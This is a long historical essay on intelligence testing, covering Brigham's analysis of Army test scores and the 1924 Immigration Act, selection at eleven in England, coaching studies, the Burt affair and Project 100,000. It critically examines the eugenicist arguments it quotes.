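The residence groups also differed in how old the men had been when they arrived. Brigham noted that the draft's age limit was 31, so men with over 20 years' residence had been in the country since childhood. They must have arrived by about age ten, and those with 16 to 20 years' residence by fifteen. The largest step in the table, 1.08 points, is between the men with 16 to 20 years' residence and those with 11 to 15, some of whom had come in their late teens. So the trend is partly a comparison of men who grew up in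 America with men who arrived as adults. One would expect this pattern if American schooling had caused the rise, though it doesn't prove that schooling did.

Brigham admitted that he could not measure adaptation separately, and instead counted it as part of intelligence. If the tests favoured people who were used to American ways, he wrote, so much the better, because "inability to respond to a 'typically American' situation is obviously an undesirable trait". A few pages later he assumed that the tests measured inborn intelligence and that any other influence on the scores was an error. He needed both positions, but they conflict. If intelligence includes familiarity with a country that people acquire by living there, then a low score soon after arrival is no evidence of poor heredity, and immigrants' children need not inherit it.

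### From residence to race

Brigham had decided that the quality of immigrants was falling, and he looked for the reason in their race. He followed Madison Grant, a prominent eugenicist who wrote *The Passing of the Great Race*, in dividing Europeans into Nordics from the north, Alpines from the centre and east, and Mediterraneans from the south. He estimated how much of each "blood" every country had, and apologised for doing so as a novice in anthropology. Nordics from non-English-speaking countries averaged 12.97 points, 1.30 more than the Alpines and 1.54 more than the Mediterraneans. Brigham concluded that the differences between nationalities were due to race, not language.

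The dates do not fit this theory well. By Brigham's own estimates, the Nordic share of immigration fell from 40–50% to 30% in the 1890s, and then to 20–25%. Yet men who had arrived between 1898 and 1902 still averaged 13.55, and the average fell sharply only among those who arrived later. Brigham acknowledged the mismatch and added a second cause, that each race was sending worse and worse representatives. He had no separate evidence for this and inferred it from the part of the fall that race did not explain. Adaptation would produce the same pattern without a second cause, because recent arrivals of any origin would score lower.

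Brigham also considered whether Nordics scored higher because they were more Americanised. He replied that the gap between the newest and oldest arrivals was too large for the change in racial mix to explain. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out Americanisation as the reason Nordics scored higher. To do that, he needed to compare Nordics and Mediterraneans who had lived in the country equally long, and his argument doesn't include that comparison.

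Even taken at face value, his figures were a poor basis for selecting people by nationality. A quarter of native-born men scored below the average immigrant. Mediterranean immigrants averaged 1.54 points below Nordics from non-English-speaking countries, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 in each group. At that spread, a randomly chosen Mediterranean immigrant would outscore a randomly chosen Nordic from those countries about one time in three.

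Brigham's policy advice followed from his belief that American intelligence was declining. He wanted immigration to be "restrictive but highly selective" and complained that the existing law favored Alpine Slavs. He thought immigration laws would bring only slight relief, and that it was more important to stop "defective strains" in the existing population from having children.

### The mental age of thirteen

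The Army scores had already led popular writers to make a more famous claim, that the typical American adult had the mind of a child. The psychologists had converted the average score of white draftees into a mental age of about 13. Lothrop Stoddard, one of these writers, put the figure at 14 and drew conclusions about the fall of civilisation.

In *The Mental Age Of Americans*, the first of six articles for the magazine The New Republic, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) called this claim "nonsense" and not merely incorrect. A mental age only compares a person with others, so the average adult can't fall below the average adult, any more than the average mile can be three quarters of a mile long. If a representative sample of adults scores below the test's adult level, the sensible conclusion is that the test's author set that level too high. Lippmann traced the problem to the norms,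 which Terman had set for California by trying out the questions on about 2,300 people. The calculations behind the Army figure assumed an adult mental age of sixteen, although, as Snyderman and Rothman (1988) note in *The IQ Controversy, the Media and Public Policy*, few of the recruits had stayed at school past fourteen.

Terman (1922) replied mostly with sarcasm in *The Great Conspiracy*, but he also gave a real answer, which was that the figure did not depend on his norms. Psychologists had also given Alpha, Beta and another of the Army's tests to large groups of ordinary schoolchildren, and on all three the average soldier scored below the average fourteen-year-old. He conceded that psychologists disagreed about how to interpret this, and that some wanted to rename his fourteen-year-old tests "Average Adult".

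That concession grants most of Lippmann's argument. Terman had established that soldiers scored lower than fourteen-year-old schoolchildren, but not that they thought like children. Many of the soldiers had left school years before, while the children did written schoolwork every weekday. If scores on this kind of test stop rising in the early teens, the average adult will have a "mental age" of thirteen or fourteen even in a healthy population.

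Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist, took this view the following year in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He objected to saying that an average adult's "mental growth" stops at fourteen. He argued that this could be true only of the narrow ability the tests measured, and that the term "mental age" had led people to forget the mind's vast number of special abilities. Boring had read most of Brigham's manuscript and had helped with the residence analysis in particular, but he still criticised the book in print in 1923.

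Lippmann and Terman also argued about heredity. In his last article, *The Future For The Tests* (1922), Lippmann asked how psychologists could make claims about inherited ability when their observations began at age four. Terman replied sarcastically, proposing research into how different kinds of baby talk and safety pins affect IQ. He also offered some evidence, including a student's unpublished finding that twins of one type resembled each other in IQ more than twins of another type did. But he agreed that the tests measured native ability "plus other things", and that nobody yet knew how much the other things mattered.

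This admission mattered more to the immigration debate than the evidence from twins. Even if heredity explains much of the difference in scores between two children who grow up in the same town, it may explain none of the difference between a man who has been in the country for three years and one who has been there for twenty.

### Objections to comparing the groups

In his book, Brigham discussed two of the psychologists who had already warned that comparisons between races meant little unless the groups had similar schooling and circumstances. Ada Arlitt had tested 343 children and found marked differences between children of the same race but different social status. Thomas Garth wanted researchers to compare only groups with nearly the same educational opportunity. Brigham replied that this would itself distort the comparison. He argued that most poor people were poor because they had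 inherited less ability, so matching groups on schooling or neighbourhood would mean comparing the best of one race with the worst of another.

Brigham had a point about matching. If ability helps people stay in school, matching on schooling removes some of the difference the researcher wants to measure. But without matching, the difference still includes all the effects of poverty and bad schools. Brigham avoided this difficulty by assuming that heredity explained most of the difference in circumstances, which was the matter in dispute. He acknowledged that the tests measured educational opportunity "to some extent". He also reported that more than half of Black recruits from the southern states had not gone beyond the third grade.

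Black writers attacked these comparisons most directly. In a reply that appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, W. E. B. Du Bois described a comparison of 4,730 Black recruits from Louisiana and Mississippi with 28,052 white recruits from Illinois. An official at Columbia University had used the result to recommend that schools train most Black children to be waiters, porters and scavengers. The comparison did not separate the effect of race from that of schooling, which differed between Illinois and the segregated South, so it could not support any conclusion about race.

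Horace Mann Bond, a young Black scholar, made a similar objection in the magazine The Crisis in June 1924. In the extract published in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, he complained that testers compared people from very different social classes, including the children of professional families on Morningside Heights in New York, and ignored the environment of modern cities.

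The anthropologist Franz Boas challenged Brigham's reading of the residence table. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*, he attacked the conclusion that Italians who had come twenty years earlier were much superior to recent arrivals.

In the Army data, men from Russia had a lower average score than men from every other country except Poland and Italy. Brigham assumed that at least half of the Russian group were Jewish, and he took their scores as evidence against the popular belief that Jews were highly intelligent. Later in the 1920s, the psychologist Nathaniel Hirsch tested about 5,500 schoolchildren, mostly the children of immigrants, in four Massachusetts factory towns. JTA's *Nordic Superiority Theory Is Exploded by Facts Revealed in Scientific Test* reports that Polish Jews ranked first and Russian Jews fourth, ahead of the Germans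 and the Americans. The exact order means little, because four factory towns are not a fair sample of the country. But it is hard to reconcile Brigham's account with a group scoring near the bottom as adult immigrants and near the top as children in American schools. Italian children still ranked low, which is consistent with his account.

### Whether the tests caused the 1924 Act

Congress first set quotas for European countries in 1921. Each country could send 3% of the number of its natives living in the United States in 1910. The Immigration Act of 1924 reduced this to 2% and used the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. From the late 1920s, a third formula was to divide about 150,000 places according to the national origins of the white population in 1920. The table gives some of the yearly quotas.

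| Country | 1922 | 1925 | 1930 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 67,607 | 51,227 | 25,957 | 25,814 |
| Czechoslovakia | 14,357 | 3,073 | 2,874 | 2,859 |
| Austria | 7,451 | 785 | 1,413 | 1,405 |
| Hungary | 5,638 | 473 | 869 | 865 |
| Greece | 3,294 | 100 | 307 | 308 |

The countries that lost most in 1925 were largely those whose emigrants had low Army scores. Two influential books, Leon Kamin's *The Science and Politics of IQ* (1974) and Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, drew a causal connection between the scores and the losses. In the extract on New Learning Online, Gould wrote that the debates in Congress "frequently invoked the army data" and that Congress might never even have considered the harsh quotas without those data and eugenicist propaganda.

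Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the legislative record in a 1983 article, which the economics site Econlib quotes at length. They found no mention of intelligence tests in the Act. Test results came up briefly in the committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, someone raised the tests once, others criticised them, and nobody defended them. Congress did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify. Snyderman and Herrnstein thought the overlap in scores between nationalities would have made the results more awkward for the Act's supporters than for its opponents. Snyderman and Rothman repeated the conclusion in 1988 and wrote that the Act would have passed even if the tests had never existed. This isn't independent confirmation, because Snyderman co-wrote both works.

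One mention in 600 pages is strong evidence against Gould on how often Congress discussed the scores. It is weaker evidence about the scores' influence, because a congressman could have read about the tests in a magazine and voted accordingly without mentioning them. Both authors defended intelligence testing, so they had a stake in the question. The Econlib article points out that Herrnstein later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, which argued for admitting more immigrants on grounds of competence.

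The order of events is better evidence that Congress did not need the tests to restrict immigration. In 1896 Congress passed a literacy requirement that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge expected to reduce immigration from southern and eastern Europe, but President Cleveland vetoed it. A literacy requirement became law in 1917, before the Army had tested anyone on a large scale. The first quotas became law in 1921, a year before Brigham's book. By then, trade unions that feared cheap labour, people who feared foreign radicals, and open racists all supported restriction. The final version of the 1924 Act passed by 308 votes to 62 in the House and 69 to 9 in the Senate. The historian John Higham concluded that Congress was expressing the will of the nation.

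Eugenics still had some influence on the Act. Albert Johnson, who sponsored it in the House, supported eugenics, and his committee appointed Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, as its expert on the subject. Laughlin gave the committee extensive statistics, including counts of immigrants in asylums and other institutions, which he took as evidence of inborn defects. The economist Joseph Gillman objected in 1924 that older immigrant communities could more often care for disabled relatives at home, while recent arrivals might have no family nearby. Laughlin's figures therefore partly measured who had relatives to look after them. Like Brigham in his table, Laughlin mistook a difference between new and settled immigrants for a difference in heredity.

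Historians also credit a eugenics subcommittee under Madison Grant with persuading Congress to use the 1890 census. Brigham had taken his theory of race from Grant and used it to interpret the Army scores. This helps explain why the quotas resembled Brigham's conclusions so closely, even if few members of Congress had read him.

The evidence therefore supports some parts of Gould's claim better than others. Eugenicists probably did influence the form of the quotas, but there is little evidence that the Army scores did, and good evidence that Congress would have restricted immigration without the scores. The scores may still have made restriction look more scientific to the public, though nobody has measured how much difference that made.

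### The retraction

In 1930 Brigham withdrew his analysis in a short paper, *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*. By then he had created the SAT, the American college admissions test, and spent several years studying what tests measure. He wrote that his earlier study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely".

Brigham gave two technical reasons. First, the Army had added up scores on tasks as different as arithmetic, word opposites and number series, and had treated the total as a measure of one thing. He now believed that the tasks measured different abilities, so two men could reach the same total in different ways, and the total had no clear meaning. Second, the combined scale for Alpha and Beta made this worse, because the two tests drew on different mixtures of abilities. On this view, no single number of points could describe the error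 in the conversion, since the right conversion would differ from group to group.

His other reason was that a test in English could fairly compare only people who had had an equal opportunity to learn English. That excluded most of the immigrants in his study and people raised in homes where the family spoke another language.

Brigham's argument about language has held up better than his argument against adding up scores. Warne and colleagues' reanalysis of Beta suggests that the totals were more meaningful than he had come to think. But a meaningful total can still be a bad measure of inborn differences between groups, and his rule about language does not cover the other ways Beta favoured men who were used to such tests.

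Brigham's retraction did not change the quotas. The national-origins formula, which took effect in July 1929, did not depend on test scores. Congress simplified the formula in 1952 and replaced the system in 1965. Greece's quota was 307 in the year of the retraction and 308 when the system was replaced.

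## Intelligence tests for sorting schoolchildren in the United States and England, 1920 to 1976

### From the Army to American classrooms

In 1920 Terman, Yerkes and three other psychologists adapted the Army's group tests for schoolchildren as the National Intelligence Tests, which let a teacher test a whole class at once. American schools had few trained teachers, and compulsory attendance and immigration had filled classrooms with children who differed widely in what they knew. The tests therefore appealed to schools as a cheap way to group pupils.

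Terman wanted schools to run five tracks, for gifted, bright, average, slow and special pupils. He argued that teachers misjudged children because they compared classmates without allowing for age. In a class of ten-year-olds, a clever eight-year-old and a slow twelve-year-old both looked average. The original IQ, which was mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, corrected for age. Terman also believed that a child's IQ changed little, so schools could plan years ahead. In 1925, the US Bureau of Education surveyed 215 cities and found that about two thirds used group intelligence tests to sort elementary pupils.

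Allowing for age was an improvement, but it couldn't explain why one ten-year-old scored higher than another. William Bagley, a professor of education at Columbia University, objected to treating a score as a limit on what schooling could do for a child. In the 1930s George Sánchez, an educator from New Mexico, argued that the scores of Spanish-speaking children partly reflected how much English their schools had taught them. Tracking could also lead to further low scores, because pupils placed in a slow track that covered less arithmetic were further behind by the next test.

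Many American schools dropped the tests or gave them less weight in the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1972 the National Education Association, a teachers' union, called for a moratorium on them, and federal judges began to restrict their use for placing children in special classes.

### What the English committees recommended

In England the tests helped decide which school a child attended. Grammar schools prepared pupils for the universities and professions, and at the start of the century most of their pupils paid fees. *The Grammar School Career* (Phillipson, 1955) reports that in the county of Northumberland in 1903, only about 20 grammar school pupils had public help, or 3 in every 1,000 children of the right age. In 1921 Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education in Newcastle, wrote a group test for the county to find able children in schools that put nobody forward for a scholarship. The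 county tested over 13,000 children in 1922.

Official committees were cautious about such tests. In 1924 Hadow's committee, which advised the Board of Education, wanted them only to supplement the existing ways of judging children. Cyril Burt, psychologist to the London County Council and later a professor at University College London, wrote two technical appendices to the committee's report, *The Hadow Report* (1924).

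Burt had more influence on the same committee's next major statement about ability, the Board of Education's *Spens Report* (1938), which based its account of children's mental development on his memorandum. The committee described general intelligence as "innate all-round intellectual ability" and said that tests could measure it approximately. Its psychologists told it that, with few exceptions, they could predict a child's final level of intelligence with some accuracy at a very early age.

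The committee then argued that if a child's IQ stays the same, the gap between that child and the average grows every year. A four-year-old who is a year behind has an IQ of 75, and at the same IQ will be two years behind at eight and nearly three years behind at eleven. By then, the committee wrote, children needed different types of education, not just different classes. The argument depends on IQ staying constant, and even if it does, the growing gap is a better reason to teach children at different speeds than to send them to different schools.

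The committee was more sceptical about selection than its views on psychology might suggest. It called the existing line between grammar school pupils and others "always artificial and often mistaken". It thought an examination could identify the children who clearly belonged in a grammar school and those who clearly did not, but could not accurately rank the children in between by merit. So it proposed two cut-offs. Children above the upper one would have a right to a place and would fill about half of those available. Those below the lower one would normally be excluded. For the middle group, schools would also use interviews and other evidence, and would sometimes prefer a child with lower marks.

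Five years later, the Board of Education's *Norwood Report* (1943) divided children into three types. Those who enjoyed learning for its own sake were to go to grammar schools, those drawn to applied science or art to technical schools, and those who dealt more easily with concrete things than with ideas to modern schools. The committee declined to examine whether these types had any psychological basis, saying it was "not necessary to pursue" such questions. Burt criticised the committee for this because he thought that children of eleven differed mainly in general intelligence and that special aptitudes appeared later.

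Norwood's committee wanted primary teachers' judgement to count most and did not ask for a decisive test either. It wanted intelligence tests to be an optional extra and every child to be reviewed by about the age of thirteen.

### The papers and the pass mark

The Education Act of 1944 made secondary schooling free. It required variety to suit pupils' "differing ages, abilities and aptitudes" (quoted in New Left Review's *The Learning Revolution*), but it did not require three types of school or a test at eleven. Local education authorities decided how to select pupils. Most, according to *A study of the inconstancy of intelligence* (Daniels, 1948), kept their old scholarship procedures and admitted more children to fill the places that fee-payers had held.

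Daniels warned that choosing the top 20% of children was much harder than choosing the top 5%. It is harder because more children score near the cut-off, so small errors change the result for many more of them. If IQs follow the bell curve, about 112 children in every 1,000 are within three points of a cut-off that admits 20%, compared with about 42 for one that admits 5%.

Children typically sat papers in English and arithmetic and an intelligence test. *The effect of practice and coaching on the performance in intelligence tests* (Lister, 1956) describes an authority that gave all three to about 3,000 children in December 1954. The top third returned in March for further papers, including another intelligence test, and the two intelligence tests made up a third of the total score. In 1957 a minister told Parliament that authorities did not rely "solely or mainly" on intelligence tests (Hansard,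 1957). This was true of the marks in the authority Lister studied, but a third of the total was enough to decide many borderline cases.

The number of grammar school places set the pass mark. Lister's authority had about 150 places for 1,426 boys, or 10.5%, and another 80 in a selective modern school that offered some of the same examination courses. Across England and Wales, 20.3% of 13-year-olds were in grammar schools or grammar streams in January 1956, according to Hansard's *Grant-Aided Grammar School Pupils*. If places had depended on IQ alone, a boy would have needed an IQ of about 119 in Lister's authority and about 112 at the national rate. A boy with an IQ of 115 would then have counted as suited to a grammar school at the national rate but not in Lister's authority.

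The pass mark could also differ between boys and girls. In Southampton, girls averaged between 1.1 and 2.3 points higher than boys each year from 1952 to 1955 on the intelligence test that all the children took before they were coached. If girls led by two points and a single pass mark admitted 20% of all children, about 22% of girls and 18% of boys would get in. But many grammar schools were single-sex and had a fixed number of places. An authority with as many places for girls as for boys had to set the girls' pass mark about two points higher, so it refused some girls who would have got in with the same scores if they had been boys.

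### Coaching and practice

In 1952 Philip Vernon, professor of educational psychology at the University of London's Institute of Education, reviewed more than forty studies of what happened when children prepared for intelligence tests. According to Lister's summary, Vernon concluded that one practice test raised a child's score by four or five points, several raised it by about ten, and systematic coaching raised it by about fourteen.

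The figure of fourteen points reached Parliament that March. According to Hansard's *Intelligence Tests*, an MP asked for a uniform rule either giving all children coaching or forbidding it. Florence Horsbrugh, the minister of education, left the matter to local authorities. Another MP said that only comprehensive schools, which take children of all abilities, would solve the problem. Horsbrugh replied that she "would rather see mistakes made in this scheme" than build more comprehensive schools before an experiment had been tried.

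Researchers at the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) objected that many of Vernon's studies were poorly designed or had little to do with English eleven-year-olds. Lister describes three larger trials, which compared children who had coaching or practice with similar children who did ordinary schoolwork. The average gains in IQ points were as follows:

| Trial | Children | Ordinary schoolwork | Practice tests | Coaching |
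|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFER, London | 1,214 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Manchester, 1951 | 548 | 4.5 | 11 | 6.3 |
| Southampton, 1951 | 684 | 2 | 5 | 9 (with practice tests) |

The comparison groups also gained, because taking the first test gave them practice. Beyond those gains, coaching added about three points in London and two in Manchester, and coaching with practice added about seven in Southampton. The Manchester children worked from a published booklet, and those near a typical pass mark of 115 gained hardly anything extra from it. Vernon revised his estimate in 1954 to eight or nine points for coaching and practice together.

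A nine-point gain was still large. If a cut-off admits 20% of children, about another 20% have IQs no more than nine points below it. Where the intelligence test made up only a third of the total score, a nine-point gain raised the overall score by about three points, which could decide a borderline case.

If every child gained the same amount, the order of merit would stay the same, and the authority could raise the pass mark. The unfairness arose because some children had more preparation than others. Lister's own experiment showed that equal preparation would not entirely remove it. He took 170 boys who had won selective places or narrowly missed them. He gave some of them three practice tests, others the same tests with an hour's coaching on each, and the rest nothing. All of them then repeated the two intelligence tests from their selection examination. Total gains over the two tests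 were 17½ points with coaching, 11½ with practice alone and 5½ with neither. But individual boys' gains varied a great deal, and Lister calculated that such a programme before selection would have affected about 15% of the grammar school places, in so far as they depended on IQ.

Psychologists disagreed about the remedy. Vernon suggested two practice tests and three hours of coaching for everyone, partly because familiarity would make children less afraid. The NFER researchers thought official practice tests were enough to offset private coaching. Southampton coached every candidate from 1952. Its earlier trial had found that scores became more valid after coaching and practice, which makes sense if preparation reduces score differences due to familiarity with the test. Those differences are a kind of construct-irrelevant variance that also affects the scores of AI models trained on test-like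 material.

Southampton had nevertheless stopped using an intelligence test by 1956. Hansard (1957) lists it among five authorities that had done so, along with Hertfordshire, Gloucester, Leicester and Merionethshire. Ten others had never used such a test.

### How many children went to the wrong school

Coaching, bad days and late development all caused errors in selection. *Admission to grammar schools* (Yates and Pidgeon, 1957), a report for the NFER, gave the best-known estimate of the total, that about one child in ten was wrongly placed even where the authority selected carefully.

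Suppose an authority has 1,000 children and 200 grammar school places, and the places should go to the 200 children who would do best there. If selection scores and how well each child would do there both follow the bell curve, the number of mistakes depends on the correlation between the two.

| Correlation | Suited and admitted | Suited but refused | Admitted but not among the 200 | Rightly refused |
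|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 129 | 71 | 71 | 729 |
| 0.85 | 139 | 61 | 61 | 739 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 750 |

An error rate of one in ten corresponds to a correlation of 0.90, which is very high for any prediction about a child's future. Selection was far better than drawing lots, which would misplace 320 of every 1,000 children. But even at 0.90, a quarter of the children who should have had a place went without one, and other children took those places.

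Most of the mistakes would have been among children near the cut-off, so Spens's committee wanted schools to treat the middle group differently. Extra evidence could help only if it predicted something the examination missed. Later transfers could also correct some mistakes, but even before the war the committee had found that transfers were uncommon and difficult to arrange.

The calculation depends on knowing how well every child would have done in a grammar school, but researchers could see this only for the children who got in. A girl in a modern school might never have the chance to study Latin or sit the examinations that would have shown her ability, so her record at fifteen could make the original decision look right. The estimate of one in ten also assumes that there was a right type of school for each child. It counts errors in sorting children between two kinds of school, and doesn't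 show whether separating them did more good than harm.

### Whether the alternatives were fairer to poor children

An authority that dropped the intelligence test still had to select children. It could give more weight to English and arithmetic papers, teachers' reports or interviews, but a child's home could affect all of these too. Defenders of the tests argued that number-series puzzles depended less on good schooling and manners than essays or interviews did. Thomson had relied on the same idea when he searched for able children in Northumberland.

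The sociologists Jean Floud and A. H. Halsey provided the best evidence for this view. With F. M. Martin, they had studied boys' entry to grammar schools in South-West Hertfordshire and Middlesbrough. Conner and Lofthouse reprint some of that study's conclusions in *Social Class and Educational Opportunity*. Boys' chances of a place varied greatly by social class, but places also closely followed measured intelligence. Floud and Halsey then looked at Hertfordshire after it dropped the test in the mid-1950s. Working-class children's chances of a grammar school place fell, while those of children from professional families rose.

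This evidence comes from one area over a few years, and something else may have changed at the same time. But it compares the test with what would replace it, which is the right comparison for an authority deciding whether to keep a test.

The tests could still have been unfair despite this finding, because a test may favour middle-class children even if it favours them less than an interview does. Macdonald called the relation between test scores and social class one of the best-documented facts in mental testing, but said psychologists still disagreed about how to interpret it. Halsey himself concluded that selection tested class as much as intelligence, and he later advised the minister who tried to abolish selection.

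### Circular 10/65 and the 1976 Act

That minister was Anthony Crosland, of the Labour party. In July 1965 his department issued Circular 10/65, which asked local authorities to submit plans for replacing selective schools with comprehensive ones but could not compel them to do so. Many authorities had already begun reorganising, and others delayed. A Conservative government withdrew the circular in 1970, but reorganisation continued because many authorities wanted it.

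Reformers drew on research into misallocation and coaching, but opposition to selection also had causes that did not depend on the test being inaccurate. Parents resented a decision at eleven that sent most children to less prestigious schools, and many reformers wanted children of different classes to go to school together. Even a perfect test would have disappointed just as many families, because the number of grammar school places would have been the same.

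In 1976 a Labour government passed an Education Act that required authorities to plan for schools without selection by ability. The next Conservative government repealed the requirement in 1979, and some areas kept their grammar schools. FFT Education Datalab's *What does North Yorkshire tell us about how reliable the 11-plus is?* (2017) shows the same problem of borderline scores forty years later. North Yorkshire let children sit the tests on two weekends and keep their best scores, to reduce the effect of chance. Northern Ireland, which had its own school system, also kept a test. Tes reported that a study by John Gardner, a professor of education, found that only 18 marks out of 150 separated the top grade from the bottom one, while the normal statistical error was 20 marks.

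### The Burt affair

Burt, who died in 1971, had published studies of identical twins raised in separate homes and used them to argue that differences in intelligence were mostly inherited. If such twins have similar IQs and their homes are no more alike than homes picked at random, the similarity in IQ is evidence for heredity.

In 1974 the American psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out that Burt's numbers were suspicious. Burt had reported a correlation of 0.771 between separated twins when he had 21 pairs, and the same figure when he had 53. Adding 32 pairs would almost certainly have changed the third decimal place. In October 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie accused Burt in *The Sunday Times* of fraud, partly because nobody could trace two women whom Burt had named as collaborators.

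Leslie Hearnshaw began Burt's biography as an admirer but concluded in 1979 that Burt had invented data. Robert Joynson and Ronald Fletcher defended him in separate books around 1990, arguing that carelessness and lost records could explain much of the evidence against him. The dispute over his intentions continued, but his twin figures are unusable either way. Later studies of separated twins by other researchers also found high correlations, so the case for a substantial hereditary influence does not depend on his data.

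The suspect figures had little to do with the creation of the eleven-plus. Burt advised the committees in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Education Act became law in 1944, but the repeated correlations date from 1955 and later. The accusations did not end selection either, since Circular 10/65 was issued eleven years before Gillie's article appeared.

Burt's earlier ideas did matter, because Spens's committee relied on them for its claim that intelligence was innate and predictable. Selection at eleven required only that intelligence be predictable. Scores can predict children's later schoolwork whether the differences between them come from heredity, books at home or good primary schools. But believing the differences were innate made it easier to accept that some children would never benefit from a grammar school education, and so to leave the number of places unchanged.

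## Entry scores for the US military, 1950 to 1991

The US military has twice admitted large numbers of people whom its cut-off score normally kept out, and could therefore see how they did. English education authorities never had this evidence for the children they refused grammar school places. From 1966 to 1971 the military deliberately admitted about 300,000 low scorers. From 1976 to 1980 it unknowingly admitted even more, because the table that converted raw scores into percentiles was wrong.

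### The test and its categories

The US military has screened recruits with the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) since January 1950. Like the Army's tests in the two world wars, it is a group test that relies heavily on verbal and arithmetic questions. Since 1976 recruits have taken it as part of the longer Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which the services also use to assign people to jobs.

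An AFQT score is a percentile, the share of a reference group who scored at or below the same level. Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues (1980), in *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)*, describe the original reference group as the 11.7 million men on active duty on 31 December 1944. A man at the 31st percentile in 1970 had therefore done at least as well as 31% of the servicemen of 1944, however his own generation compared with them. The services group the percentiles into categories:

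| Category | Percentiles | Approximate share of the reference group |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 7% |
| II | 65–92 | 28% |
| IIIA | 50–64 | 15% |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 19% |
| IV | 10–30 | 21% |
| V | 1–9 | 9% |

The draft law of 1948 set a minimum score on the Army's wartime test, and that score became the floor of Category IV. People below it, in Category V, could not normally serve. Each service set its own standard above that floor. All of them took men in Categories I to III, but they differed in how many they accepted from Category IV.

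### Project 100,000

In August 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the military would accept 100,000 men a year whom it would previously have rejected. Bateman's *Project 100,000* describes the change as a cut in the minimum AFQT score from 31 to 10.

McNamara argued that the tests underestimated men from poor homes, who were "not brain-poor at birth". He also believed the services could teach these men skills that would get them out of poverty. In 1964 a presidential task force had reported that a third of young men did not qualify for service, and Congress had then refused to pay for a programme of remedial education and medical treatment. McNamara could lower the entry standards without asking Congress for money.

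Critics have long said that the real purpose of Project 100,000 was to fill the ranks for Vietnam without drafting middle-class students. Warne (2026), in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, rejects this. He points out that the idea was older than the war, that McNamara did not mention a shortage of men in his speech, and that the services had taken a larger share of low scorers in the Second World War and in Korea. These points are good evidence about why McNamara started the programme, but weaker evidence about why the military kept it going, since Warne also thinks that the war would have forced standards down anyway.

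Warne counts 341,127 men who had entered by December 1971, and other accounts put the total as high as 354,000. About 9% of them had a medical problem such as being overweight, and the rest had low scores, mostly between the 10th and 15th percentiles. More than a third of the men were Black, compared with 11% of Americans, and the median recruit read at a sixth-grade level. The services had not wanted these men, so the Defense Department had to set quotas.

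The department tracked the men against a comparison group of other recruits:

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Passed training for their assigned job | 90% | 96% |
| Minor punishment within about two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court-martial within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the fourth or fifth enlisted rank in 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

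The Defense Department judged that most of these men became satisfactory servicemen, and the table supports that view. But it also shows that they failed basic training and faced courts-martial about twice as often as other recruits. Later critics stress the burden on the military. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, the men needed up to four times as much training time on some tasks, and up to six times as much prompting. Whether a failure rate of 5.4% is acceptable when the usual rate is 2.5% depends on the consequences of a failure and on who else would have filled the place.

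The table probably understates the difference in ability, because the services gave most of these men simpler jobs to learn. When the Navy put 30 of them through its courses in repairing aircraft frames, with extra help and time, six failed the final course. The usual failure rate for the sequence was 1.2%. The 30 men were much closer to the other trainees on practical tasks such as metalworking than on tests of job knowledge.

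An Army study of four jobs compared men in Category IV with men who had higher entry scores, using real tasks that examiners scored objectively. The higher scorers did better straight after training. The gap closed among tank crewmen and cooks, but only after five years or more, and it never closed among repairmen and supply specialists. Supervisors nevertheless rated most men in every category as satisfactory. Both findings can be true, because a supervisor who only has to decide whether a man is good enough will not record how much better another man is.

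Discharge rates are harder to interpret. Up to June 1969, the services discharged between 3.7% and 11.1% of Project 100,000 men early. In the following year, the Marine Corps discharged 37.8% of its share. The military was leaving Vietnam and needed fewer people, so the later figure partly reflects how much the Corps wanted to keep these men, not just how well they performed.

### Deaths in Vietnam, and life afterwards

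The military news site SOFREP repeats a common claim that these men died in Vietnam at about three times the rate of other troops. The evidence for any overall rate is poor. One book gives 5,478 deaths, or 1.6% of the men, based on an unnamed insider. An unpublished report found that 0.4% of those who entered in 1969 had died by the end of 1970, but Warne thinks this rate is too low to apply to all the men.

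The best comparison covers Marines with two-year tours. Of the Project 100,000 men, 4.82% died, compared with 4.17% of a random sample of other Marines who joined at about the same time. Warne calculates that a gap this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.207). The Project 100,000 death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly lower than that of other Marines to about 40% higher, but not three times as high. However, the comparison leaves out the Army, where seven in ten Project 100,000 men served.

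The policy could have done harm even if death rates within a service were equal. According to UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *Project 100,000*, 37% of the men got combat-related jobs, compared with 22% of the control group. A man's score could put him in more danger by sending him to the infantry, even if he was no more likely to die there than other infantrymen.

Accounts also conflict over how many of these men went to Vietnam. A book review on HistoryNet says they were "overwhelmingly" sent there. Warne says it is almost a mathematical certainty that most were not, because the Army never had more than 20% of its manpower in Vietnam. His argument doesn't work, because 20% is the largest share that was there at any one time. If soldiers served for two years and spent one of them in Vietnam, about 40% would have gone, and more among men with combat jobs. The true share could be above or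 below half.

Finding out whether the programme helped the men, as McNamara had promised, requires comparing them with similar men who did not serve, rather than with other servicemen as above. The two studies that attempted this disagree. In one, veterans from the lowest part of Category IV earned more at age 24 than non-veterans, by 7.5% if they had finished high school and 12.8% if they had not. In the other, a follow-up in 1986 and 1987, Project 100,000 veterans earned 28% less per hour than non-veterans, and 16% of them were unemployed, compared with 3% of non-veterans.

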